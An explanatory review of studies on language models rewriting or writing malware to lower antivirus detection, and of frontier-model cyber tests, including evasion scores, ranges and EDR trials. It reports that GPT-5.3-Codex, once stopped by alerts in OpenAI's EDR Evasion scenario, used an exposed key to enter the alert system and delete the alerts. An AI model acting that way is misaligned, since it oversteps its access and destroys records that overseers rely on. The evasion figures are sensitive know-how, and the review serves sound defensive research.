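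The team also tried 80 working variants on computers protected by six antivirus products. During the first week, none of the products detected any of the 20 keylogger variants. Scanning missed all the ransomware variants too, but three products stopped every one when it ran. About three months later, after the team had uploaded the variants to VirusTotal, five of the six products detected keylogger variants by scanning.

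The first-week misses are hard to attribute to GPT-3.5 because the six products might have missed the original programs too. The team checked the originals only on VirusTotal, where few engines flagged the keylogger or the ransomware.

Unit 42's software, in its late 2024 work on JavaScript, simulated each rewritten script and discarded any whose behaviour had changed. Broken scripts should therefore inflate its 88% success rate much less than they inflate the figures for *LLMalMorph*. The company cites the phishing script as evidence that the effect extended beyond its own classifier. That script had 13 detections on VirusTotal before it was rewritten, none afterwards, and still none four days later. Unit 42 says detections also fell significantly for its other samples, but it gives no average.

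The number in The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) comes from a separate, defensive part of the project. Unit 42 used a model to turn phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier into 10,000 new samples, then retrained its classifier on those samples. The classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. Attackers' newer scripts evidently resembled the model's rewrites closely enough for the extra training to help.

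Tran and colleagues tested a similar defence on Android apps. They reproduced the rewriting method of *LLMalMorph* with a model of only 3.8 billion parameters, and used a different model to write extra training examples for their classifier. The best version of this training raised the classifier's accuracy from 34% to 44% on rewritten versions of apps it had not seen in training, and from 48% to 70% on rewritten versions of apps it had. Each test used 100 apps, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but retraining seems to recover much more of the lost accuracy when the defender already has the original malware.

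### A test on three files

Very small tests can produce much more extreme results. *SecRL-Prune* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and El-Khatib, 2026) studied whether code models can still rewrite programs after compression, which removes parts of a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Most of the paper tests this on ordinary programming problems. In a case study, two compressed models each rewrote one function in each of three malicious scripts from a public collection.

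The number of engines that detected the first script fell from 28 of 63 to 12 after one model rewrote it and to 9 after the other did. For the second script, detections fell from 25 of 63 to 7 and 6, and for the third, from 9 of 62 to 1 with both models. The researchers checked that the rewritten scripts still worked. They describe the drops as striking, but call the test an illustrative case study and do not claim it is a statistical evaluation.

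Caution is warranted because two of the three scripts belong to the same malware family, so the test covers only two kinds of malware. The researchers compared one scan before rewriting with one scan after, without a control such as a random edit of the same size. Since the originals came from a public malware collection, some engines may have recognised only those exact files, so that any change would have prevented detection.

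The results of *LLMalMorph* show that a test of three programs can give very different results depending on which ones a researcher picks. With the same model and method, the average fall in detection would have been nearly 20 points for Exeinfector, RansomWar and HiddenVNC, but about 1 point for Conti, Babuk and Predator. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues do show that a model of about 7 billion parameters, even after losing some of its capacity, can rewrite part of a short script and leave it working. But their three files are too few to establish how much this usually lowers detection.

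### Why newer models could get different results

An experiment like *LLMalMorph* is a good way to measure how often an ordinary model, helped by a competent programmer, can change known malware enough for some static engines to miss it, and how often the change breaks the malware. The variants were not tested against EDR. The researchers used sandboxes to check whether they still worked, and the engines on both scanning services relied mainly on static detection.

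The results also come from older models, Codestral from 2024 and the even earlier GPT-3.5. Many of the failures were programming errors. During the project, models called functions that didn't exist, left code unfinished and made mistakes with cryptographic libraries. Codestral also worked on one function at a time because models of its kind couldn't handle larger projects. Models have since become far better at programming, so the first changes to expect are more working variants and less time spent on repairs.

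Those changes alone could help attackers considerably, even if the average detection rate stayed the same. If a newer model produced the same 449 lower-scoring variants but 95% of them worked, the number an attacker could use would rise from about 230 to about 430. The attacker would also need less skill because there would be fewer repairs to make, so people who couldn't have fixed Codestral's mistakes might be able to use the method.

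It is less clear whether detection would fall further. A single signature still matched every variant that the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for Hortea and colleagues, so better code is not necessarily harder to detect. But *LLMalMorph* did not test the limits of Codestral either, because it evaluated one version of each rewritten function, started with the files that had the fewest functions, and did not optimise the variants against any detector. Vendors have also updated their engines since those scans, so a current model could reduce detection by more or less than the 10 to 15 points that Codestral achieved on several programs.

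## Experiments in which models write malware from scratch

An attacker who has a model write a new program doesn't need the source code of existing malware, which the rewriting experiments required. But detection scores are harder to interpret, since a new program may score low whether a person or a model wrote it. Instead of using antivirus scores, Hortea and colleagues studied how much a model's output varies when it writes the same malicious program repeatedly.

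### Two hundred versions of one program

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 versions of a program that imitates data theft. One part of the program finds files, another encrypts them, a third sends them to a server, and a main script runs the parts in order. The researchers chose Lua, a small scripting language, partly because a Lua script needs no compiling, so a scanner would examine the same text the model wrote.

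For 100 of the versions, the model received only a description of what the program had to do. For the other 100, the researchers also told it to make each version different from earlier ones.

Every version had to work. A second instance of the model tested the first three parts and returned any errors for correction. An ordinary script then ran the complete program in an isolated environment, decrypted the data that reached a dummy server, and compared it byte for byte with the original files. This check is much stricter than the comparison of API calls in *LLMalMorph*, and nobody had to repair the code by hand. But the programs were shorter than most of those in *LLMalMorph*. The encryption part, usually the longest, was 60 to 600 lines long.

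### Structural and semantic distance

The researchers used two measures of how much the versions differed. Structural distance compares how two programs are put together. Software turns each program into a tree, in which a loop might be a branch and the instructions inside it smaller branches. It then counts the fewest points on the tree (nodes) that someone would have to add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other:

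structural distance = fewest edits ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree

If the larger tree has 500 nodes and the conversion takes 190 edits, the distance is 0.38. Two programs with identical trees have a distance of 0.

Semantic distance is meant to measure how much two programs differ in what they do. A separate model, trained on code, converts each program into a list of numbers, and programs with similar purposes should produce similar lists. The distance is close to 0 when the two lists follow nearly the same pattern. The measure is rough because it depends on which features of code the model learned to represent.

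Each batch of 100 versions contains 4,950 possible pairs. The table shows the average distance between them.

| Part of the program | Structural, no instruction to vary | Structural, told to vary | Semantic, no instruction to vary | Semantic, told to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
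| Main script | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The model varied its code considerably without being told to, except in the main script, which was almost the same every time. Telling it to vary the code made a large difference to the main script but only a small one to the other parts. The instruction did eliminate near-copies, however. With it, even the two most similar encryption parts were 0.26 apart.

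The model's encryption parts also remained varied across 100 attempts. Without the instruction, the average distance between a new part and all the earlier ones fell only from 0.43 to 0.36.

The semantic distances were much lower, as expected for programs that all do the same job. The researchers also used an algorithm that groups programs with close neighbours and leaves the rest ungrouped. When comparing structure, it left 88–93% of the instructed versions ungrouped for three of the four parts, but only 2% for the part that sends files. An analyst who sorted new malware into families by structure alone would have had trouble classifying most of these programs.

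When the algorithm used semantic distance instead, the instructed versions formed a single group for three of the four parts. Defenders usually want to recognise a new version as a relative of known malware, and a tool that groups the versions together does that. The tool would also have to distinguish them from harmless programs, which the study didn't include. Hortea and colleagues see the grouping as a problem for defenders, because a model that reads code can't tell the versions apart.

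### Why one signature was enough

The researchers then looked for code sequences of up to ten words or symbols that many versions shared. They ignored sequences made up entirely of Lua's own keywords, operators and standard names, which harmless programs would also contain.

According to the study's abstract, a single signature detects every version, but in the detailed results some parts needed up to three. One signature matched all 100 versions in each batch for the main script and the part that sends files. Matching every version of the encryption part took up to three signatures without the instruction to vary and up to two with it. With that instruction, the part that finds files also needed up to two.

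Both counts are correct, because every complete program contains all four parts. A defender who has the complete program can rely on one signature from the main script or the sending part. The higher numbers apply only to someone who has to recognise the finding or encrypting part separately from the rest.

Programs can differ greatly in structure and still share a signature, because structural distance reflects the whole program, while a signature can match on one short stretch that stays the same. Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow".

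However, this result depends on the study's modular design. The researchers fixed how the parts connected so that they would fit together, and the shared stretches came from those connections. Other malware written by a model won't necessarily have such a convenient signature. They also picked the best signatures after seeing all 100 versions, whereas a vendor often has to start with one or two and guess which features will recur. The researchers didn't measure how often the signatures would match harmless programs.

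The study used no commercial detector, and the researchers explicitly left out behavioural detection, so its distances don't measure evasion rates. A batch with an average structural distance of 0.43 might evade every product or none.

### What each working program cost

Each working program cost $0.41 without the instruction to vary and $0.73 with it. These figures assume a discount for text that the researchers sent to the model repeatedly. At the full list price, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16.

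Both sets of figures seem to leave out the testing done by the model. The cost table covers 419 requests for one batch and 447 for the other, which exactly match the numbers of requests to write code. Testing took another 326 and 344 requests. Including them would raise the cost, though probably to no more than a few dollars per program. These costs also exclude the time the researchers spent building the system.

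The model rarely needed many attempts. Each program took at least seven requests, including those for testing, and the average was 7.5 without the instruction and 7.9 with it. The instructed versions cost more mostly because their requests were longer, since the model had to read about its earlier work.

At these prices, 1,000 instructed versions would cost between $730 and $1,160 before testing, while a packer can produce 1,000 different-looking copies of a program for almost nothing. The model's versions differ more deeply than packed copies do, but Hortea and colleagues didn't test whether this makes them harder to detect. Attackers care more about the cost of each program that gets past a victim's defences, since extra versions are of little use if one signature detects them all. The study doesn't include the data needed to calculate that cost.

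### Small models and broken code

A model that runs on an attacker's own computer would avoid these charges and the provider's monitoring. Hortea and colleagues had seven small open models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, write the part that finds files. The five smallest models never produced a working script in 19,771 attempts. The second largest succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the largest produced 126 working scripts in 2,480 attempts (5.1%).

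The largest model's scripts nevertheless looked more diverse than Claude's. Their average structural distance was 0.45 and their average semantic distance 0.42, compared with 0.35 and 0.07 for Claude's versions of the same part without the instruction to vary. The researchers read the scripts and found ordinary sentences in the middle of the code, calls to functions that don't exist, and unfinished blocks.

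Faults like these increase both distances, because working programs for the same task have to share some steps, while broken ones can fail in many different ways. Diversity scores therefore mean little unless the programs work. Oddly, some scripts with these faults had passed the tests, so the tests for this part may have been too lenient.

The researchers conclude that current open models aren't reliable enough for this kind of malware, but that conclusion goes well beyond what they tested. Codestral, the open model in *LLMalMorph*, has 22 billion parameters, almost 15 times as many as their largest model. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used language models to carry out a ransomware attack, from exploring the computer to producing the ransom note. It worked even with modest open models, although its developers left out advanced evasion.

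### The 977 programs of MalGEN

Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, also got much better results from open models. They gave eight code models, with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, malicious tasks for Windows and Linux. The models' code produced an executable file in 977 of 1,920 cases, or 51%. The rate ranged from 35% for the weakest model to 81% for the strongest.

Unlike Hortea and colleagues, Saha and Shukla submitted their programs to VirusTotal. An average of 3.8% to 7.1% of its engines, or about three to five out of 75, flagged each file, depending on the model that wrote it. Of all the files, 45.7% evaded every engine.

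It isn't clear how many of these programs did what they were supposed to do, because Saha and Shukla counted a case as a success if it produced an executable. The programs did do something when run, though. Saha and Shukla ran them in a sandbox, where software labelled their behaviour using MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every program showed behaviour from at least three of the catalogue's broad categories, and about a third showed signs of ransomware.

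However, Saha and Shukla don't report checking each program against its assigned task. Two of the most common labels were for gathering information about the computer and listing its files, which many harmless programs also do. Labels for stealing data or contacting an attacker's server were less common, probably because the test provided no server for the programs to contact. Some of the files that no engine flagged may therefore have done little harm.

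Saha and Shukla attribute the low scores to unusual structures that existing products fail to recognise. The scanner test can't confirm this because it had no control group of new programs that people wrote for the same tasks. Without that comparison, an average of about 5% isn't remarkable, since the simpler payload in Apostolopoulos and colleagues' experiment averaged 6%, even though people wrote it and nobody obfuscated it.

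For the behavioural test, Saha and Shukla trained seven standard classifiers on sandbox recordings of existing malware and harmless programs. The classifiers caught 84–93% of the existing malware held back for testing but 63–76% of the model-written programs, a drop of 17–21 percentage points for each classifier.

The classifiers still recognised most of the model-written programs, but Saha and Shukla give no separate result for the files that no VirusTotal engine had flagged. The classifiers also raised far too many false alarms for a commercial product. In the test with the model-written programs, 20% to 33% of their alarms were false. These results therefore can't show how well EDR would have detected the programs, but they do suggest that the programs' behaviour resembled known malware more than their code did.

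*Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrary result from a 2023 study by Pa Pa and colleagues, in which one EDR product missed every malicious tool that ChatGPT had written. As with the scanner test, this result shows that using ChatGPT helped the tools evade detection only if the product would have caught equally new tools written by people.

### Novelty and skill at evasion

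A new file can get a low detection score for two reasons. It may be unfamiliar, in which case detection should rise once vendors have seen it or something similar. Or the model may have written it in a way that makes it hard to detect even after vendors have seen examples. Only the second reason would show that the model is good at evasion.

One way to separate these explanations is to keep submitting versions over time. Botacin did this in an early experiment, described in *GPThreats-3*, with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 couldn't write a complete malicious program, but it could write short functions. Botacin's software combined these into 4,820 working variants with the same ten functions, and between 4 and 55 engines on VirusTotal flagged each variant.

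Over the 14 days of submissions, engines detected later variants more often than earlier ones, which Botacin attributes to antivirus updates during the test. The batch of GPT-3.5 variants that Huang and colleagues held back showed the same pattern. If the low initial detection scores had come mainly from skill at evasion, new variants should have kept them for longer.

Malware that a model writes from scratch can still be detected. Roedig and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that tested two ways of getting a model to write malware. VirusTotal's engines missed the programs from one method but consistently caught those from the other.

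GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models, so Botacin's results provide little evidence about what a current model could write. They are more useful for judging vendors, who can learn to recognise a series of related programs within days.

But an attacker may not need a program to stay undetected for more than a few days. If a thief needs only an hour to copy a company's files, it doesn't matter whether antivirus products recognise the program the following week. If a model can write another new program for the next victim, that program can also go unrecognised because it is new, even if the attacker has no skill at evasion. The ransomware group FunkSec's rapid succession of builds suggests that criminals already value a fast supply of new versions.

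Roedig and colleagues had a commercial coding assistant write a script that copies a folder and sends it to a server, then write static rules to detect the script. In each later round, the assistant wrote a new version that got past the existing rules, then updated the rules to catch it. It wrote seven versions of the script in total.

The researchers conclude that static detection puts defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can produce new versions easily while defenders have to work hard to write new rules. Their experiment only partly supports this, since the assistant wrote the new rules as easily as the new scripts. The attacker had a clearer advantage in timing, because a defender can't write a rule for a version nobody has seen. Static detection may therefore fail to protect the first victim, however easy the rules become to write.

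The experiment also favored the attacker. The assistant could check each new script against the defender's rules before releasing it, and the rules were narrow. Roedig and colleagues acknowledge that a person would probably have written broader ones. They used only their own small detector, so the results don't show how a commercial product would have performed.

The scripts' behaviour hardly changed. All seven versions read the same folder, packed it into an archive and connected to the same server, and a monitoring tool raised warnings about each of them. The tool was almost certain to catch them, because the researchers had written its rules for that folder and server. The test also included no harmless programs, such as a backup program, which might do the same three things. Still, the result illustrates why producing new code helps attackers less against behavioural detection.

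Using a model to produce new malware easily helps attackers only to the extent that they couldn't already get the same novelty from other tools. Any packer can give malware a new whole-file fingerprint. A model might offer more, because a newly written program, unlike a packed one, has no familiar code to expose in memory. Showing that this is an advantage over packing would require running packed and newly written malware against the same full security products.

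Botacin made a much simpler comparison, using three real malware programs whose source code had leaked. GPT-3 edited the code of each program, after Botacin had taught it by hand how to make the edits, and a well-known packer processed the unedited versions. Out of 70 engines, the number that flagged each program changed as follows:

| Program | Original | Packed | Edited by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
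| Alina | 52 | 50 | 43 |
| Dexter | 38 | 37 | 35 |
| Trochilus | 27 | 24 | 24 |

GPT-3's edits did better than the packer on two programs and equally well on the third, Trochilus. On one of the two, Dexter, the advantage was two engines, which is small enough for ordinary changes in VirusTotal's verdicts to account for it. A well-known packer is also a weak baseline, and Botacin notes that attackers could get results similar to GPT-3's with a conventional obfuscation tool that works during compiling.

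## Tests of frontier models on exploit writing and on avoiding detection

Model developers, companies that work with them, and government institutes run most of the tests of hacking ability in frontier models, the most capable models available. Much of this testing measures how well models can break into computers, and those scores rose steeply in 2026. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, also measures how well they avoid detection, and OpenAI's models have stayed at about 50% on that measure.

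### Breaking in and staying unnoticed

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is the code or input that misuses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a flaw that lets an outsider corrupt a program's memory. Finding the flaw means spotting the faulty lines of code, while exploiting it means working out which input will corrupt the memory so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's commands.

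Both the attacker and the tester can usually tell at once whether an exploit worked. Testers often put a secret piece of text, called a flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. An attacker with a private copy of the target program can also fail hundreds of times without anyone else knowing.

Whether an attacker avoids detection depends on the people and software monitoring the system. The attacker usually can't see the defender's rules, and if nothing visibly happens, the security team may just not have acted yet. A failed attempt can also make the next one fail, because the defender may lock an account or disconnect a machine from the network.

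Suppose an attacker uses an exploit to take over a company's web server and starts copying the customer database. If EDR detects the copying and isolates the server a minute later, the attacker gets very little, even though the exploit worked. A test that ends when the model takes over the server would record a complete success.

### Irregular's scores

Irregular's short challenges fall into three groups: common network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion, which tests whether a model can get around detection, monitoring and other defensive controls. Irregular also has a set of long scenarios, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan a multi-stage attack and recover when something goes wrong.

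The table combines Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex with its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The reruns come from the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report that OpenAI published with that model in February 2026.

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evasion | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, first test | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% |
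| GPT-5.2-Codex, rerun | 68% | 75% | 52% | not given |
| GPT-5.2, rerun | 100% | 80% | 53% | not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same report. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score for vulnerabilities rose by 15 percentage points and the score for long scenarios by 32. The evasion score rose by 1 point, which Irregular calls essentially unchanged.

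Comparisons across reports are less precise. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 11 points lower on network attacks when Irregular retested it, so using different challenges or supporting software can apparently change a score substantially. Its evasion score changed by 3 points. All the evasion scores in the table are within 4 points of one another, so they are not evidence that any of these models is better at evasion than the rest.

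GPT-6 Astra's 52% score on the evasion challenges is an average, which may combine defences the model usually gets past with defences it never does. The model solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. It scored 100% in the other two groups, so the two challenges it never solved must both be evasion challenges, and it must have solved the remaining evasion challenges more than 52% of the time on average. A few very hard challenges could also keep the score flat while models improve in ways the test doesn't measure.

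The evasion score also covers security controls and monitoring systems in general, not just malware detection, and Irregular doesn't break it down by type of defence. The reports don't give a score for a skilled person using conventional tools, so they measure what the models can do but not how much they would add to what a skilled attacker can already do.

Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex could help moderately skilled attackers and support experts on narrow tasks. Irregular thought these abilities would transfer less well to real operations where attackers must stay undetected, and warned against treating the scores as a measure of "real-world attack effectiveness".

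Epoch AI's review gives comparable scores for Anthropic's Claude models only on the long scenarios, where Claude Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and the later Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that scores from different developers were comparable. None of the review's roughly fifteen sets of cyber tests is devoted to evasion, so a model could rise far in Epoch AI's combined ranking without getting better at avoiding detection.

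Models trained for one purpose may behave differently from these general ones. In 2025 the security company Outflank reported that a small model trained for evasion, at a cost of roughly $1,500, got past one commercial product about 8% of the time. That figure and Irregular's scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model was better.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show more clearly where the model failed. On CVE-Bench, a public collection of web applications with real vulnerabilities, the model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI used 34 of the collection's 40 applications. The model had to probe each application from outside, without its source code or a description of the vulnerability.

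The CVE-Bench score is the average success rate of single attempts, so models that reliably succeed on the first try score higher. OpenAI considers this consistency important partly because a consistent model might evade systems that look for large numbers of attempts. Better exploit writing could therefore make an attack harder to notice even if the model got no better at evasion, since fewer failed attempts would leave fewer traces.

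OpenAI's other main test, Cyber Range, consists of 15 scenarios in simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%), while GPT-5.2-Codex had passed eight. The three scenarios GPT-5.3-Codex failed were one about forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic, one about a leaked access token, and EDR Evasion. OpenAI describes the unsolved scenarios as its hardest on evading defences and on network infrastructure.

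In EDR Evasion, the model has to break into a second machine, learn the network's detection rules, and finish its task without triggering so many of them at once that it is locked out for a while. GPT-5.2-Codex and the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed this scenario too.

GPT-5.3-Codex at first completed the scenario, but by a route OpenAI hadn't intended. The model gained the access it needed and set off enough alerts to be stopped. It then found a key that OpenAI's own set-up had left exposed, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model's later attempts to do something similar failed.

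A real company could easily leave a key unprotected too, so the same method could work outside a test. But the model succeeded by finding an exposed secret, which is close to the work it does well in the exploitation tests. It had not learned to complete the task without setting off alerts. If a company protected its alert system properly, the alerts the model had already set off would still be on record.

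A test with "evasion" in its name may depend mostly on exploit writing rather than on avoiding detection. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario called Firewall Evasion by exploiting a network service, obtaining a privileged account and using that account to change the network's rules.

A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so one that succeeds once (6% of the time) gets the same mark as one that always succeeds. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can do something at all, but it greatly overstates the danger in a monitored network, where failed attempts might alert the defenders before one succeeds.

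Failing all 16 attempts doesn't prove that a model can never succeed, either. If its true chance of success were one in six and the attempts were independent, the chance of 16 failures in a row would be:

(5/6)^16 ≈ 0.05

A model with that level of ability would therefore fail the whole scenario about one time in 20. Three successive Codex models failed it, which makes a high success rate unlikely, but a single scenario is weak evidence about evasion in general.

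OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges don't yet represent a well-protected target, where defences and monitoring might interrupt the model. They also contain fewer distractions than a network that has been in use for years, which makes the right path easier to find. OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

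### How far exploit writing has come

Epoch AI combined its tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) similarly call Mythos Preview a step-change over earlier frontier models. They were most concerned that it could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

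Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded in their software was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so companies may have found more because they spent more on looking.

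The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, got a more modest result from Mythos Preview, which reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Like the malware experiments, this test lacks a comparison with an older tool run on the same code with the same budget.

Later models have gone further. ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. A model reads a description of each vulnerability and earns points for each of 16 levels of control it achieves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so this test can no longer show whether newer models are better.

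ExploitBench leaves the browser engine's standard protections switched on. These make vulnerabilities harder to exploit, but they don't detect or report attacks. A perfect score therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra could get past real defences. It doesn't show that the model could evade malware detection.

Another of Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system and one in a current mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the people responsible for the products.

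GPT-6 Astra also exploited a new vulnerability in a common browser's engine, but the testers had switched off an outer layer of protection that an attacker would need another exploit to get through. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, and Irregular reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. So a model can score 100% on one exploit test and still fail most challenges in a harder one.

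### The Zero Energy range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out complete attacks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI observed that when testers directed the model to attack and gave it network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days.

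AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many recommended security practices.

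According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

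Besides using existing tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the range to last a lot longer.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. An error in the set-up also gave the models extra access at the start. No security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

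The lack of defenders matters most for detection. A median run of 15.4 hours is fast for breaking into a protected network, but it would give a security team most of a day to respond to an early alert. But the models had little reason to avoid detection, since no alert could end a run. They might have acted more carefully in a monitored network, so even a complete record of their detectable activity wouldn't show how easy they would be to detect there.

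Zero Energy is strong evidence that current models can break into a reasonably secure network and move through it by themselves. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both models. The result is consistent with Irregular's flat evasion scores, because GPT-6 Astra could find a route through the whole network without having to hide.

### What happened when the defences responded

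A range with working defences can produce very different results, even with no human operator. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested an automated attacker against a commercial EDR product in a laboratory network of eight machines. The attacker was software, sold by the researchers' own company, Horizon3.ai, that imitates how real intruders move between machines.

The researchers wanted to compare two language models as defenders. After each attack, a model looked at the results and chose which of the EDR's protective settings to change. But the EDR also had its own automatic response system, which the researchers left at its default, full automation.

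In early trials, this system repeatedly restricted user accounts, isolated machines, and stopped the attacker from stealing passwords or moving through the network, so several runs in a row produced almost no data. It cut new attacks short because accumulated alerts from earlier runs had raised its estimate of the risk to each machine.

Between runs, Prinos and Brush had to close the old alerts, reconnect the machines, reset their risk scores and manually lift the restrictions on user accounts. A real attacker can't have the defenses reset this way. In an ordinary cyber range, however, each attempt usually starts from a clean network, so a model that set off alerts and failed can try again against defenses that have no record of the first attempt.

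This result doesn't mean that the EDR would have stopped the same attacker on its first visit. A company that nobody has attacked recently hasn't accumulated old alerts, so it is more like the laboratory after a reset. In the first and last runs of Prinos and Brush's main trials, the EDR detected something in 86% to 100% of the recorded events but prevented only 0% to 15%.

The researchers calculated those percentages by joining the attacker's log to the EDR's log and counting the resulting records, which aren't the same as separate attacks. The four starting runs alone contained 9,880 records, while the attacker took only about 2,388 actions in the whole experiment. Many of the records must therefore reflect repeated entries or the EDR's own activity, which probably inflates the detection figure. Even so, the gap between detecting attacks and preventing them is large enough to matter.

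The product's behaviour also changed from day to day. On the same network with the same settings, its automatic system recorded 111 blocks in a starting run on 18 May and 991 in another two days later. Built-up alerts may have caused some of the increase. Someone who tested a model on the first date and a conventional tool on the second could easily have credited the model with a difference that came from the EDR. A fair comparison would need to alternate the two and reset the network each time.

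The experiment provides little evidence of how well a frontier model would avoid detection, because the language models in it were defending. It also covered only one attacker, one product and one small network. The researchers switched off the product's cloud-based protection because it might have changed during the tests, so a normal installation could have done better. A capable model might also do better than the attacker in the experiment. When alerts stopped GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's range, it looked for a way to remove them, whereas a less flexible attacker might have repeated its mistake.

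### What ranges without defenders leave unmeasured

AISI has said that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. It later reported on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls but still no active defenders. A mistake in such a range wastes time and money, but in a monitored network it also gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

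A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every step of an attack has the same chance, p, of causing an alert that leads the defender to stop it. If the steps are independent, an attack that needs n steps goes undisturbed with probability:

(1 − p)^n

If each step has a 5% chance of being detected, a 20-step attack goes undetected about 36% of the time and a 60-step attack less than 5% of the time. A model that could reliably complete both attacks would score 100% on each in an undefended test range.

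The same formula shows how better exploit writing can also help an attacker avoid detection. With a 5% risk per step, a model that needed 20 steps instead of 60 would raise its chance of finishing undisturbed from 5% to 36%. Cutting the risk per step to 1% would help more, raising the chance for the 20-step attack to about 82%. Tests on an undefended range can show whether a model needs fewer steps, but they can't measure the risk per step.

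These numbers are invented, and real steps aren't independent. Prinos and Brush's early trials suggest that alerts add up, making later steps riskier than earlier ones. An attacker who starts with a valid password may also trigger fewer alerts than one who has to break in, which is one reason the extra starting access in Zero Energy could matter in a defended version of the test.

A more useful test would put the same model in the same network with EDR running, and record when the first alert appeared, when the defence responded and what the attacker had achieved by then. Skilled people would also have to attack the same network with conventional tools to provide a baseline. Reporting only whether the model was detected would hide cases in which it finished before the defence responded.

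The test would also need to include security analysts, because EDR often leaves decisions to them. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these were connected to real attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. An attack that triggers an alert can still succeed if no analyst notices that alert in time.

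## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Cyber ranges measure what attackers achieve with a model, but not what they would achieve without one. The most direct way to measure both is a randomised trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to use either the model or only ordinary tools.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 AI-agent teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams picked their own category, so part of the gap may come from differences in who signed up for each. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation roughly evenly between groups, more reliably when the groups are larger.

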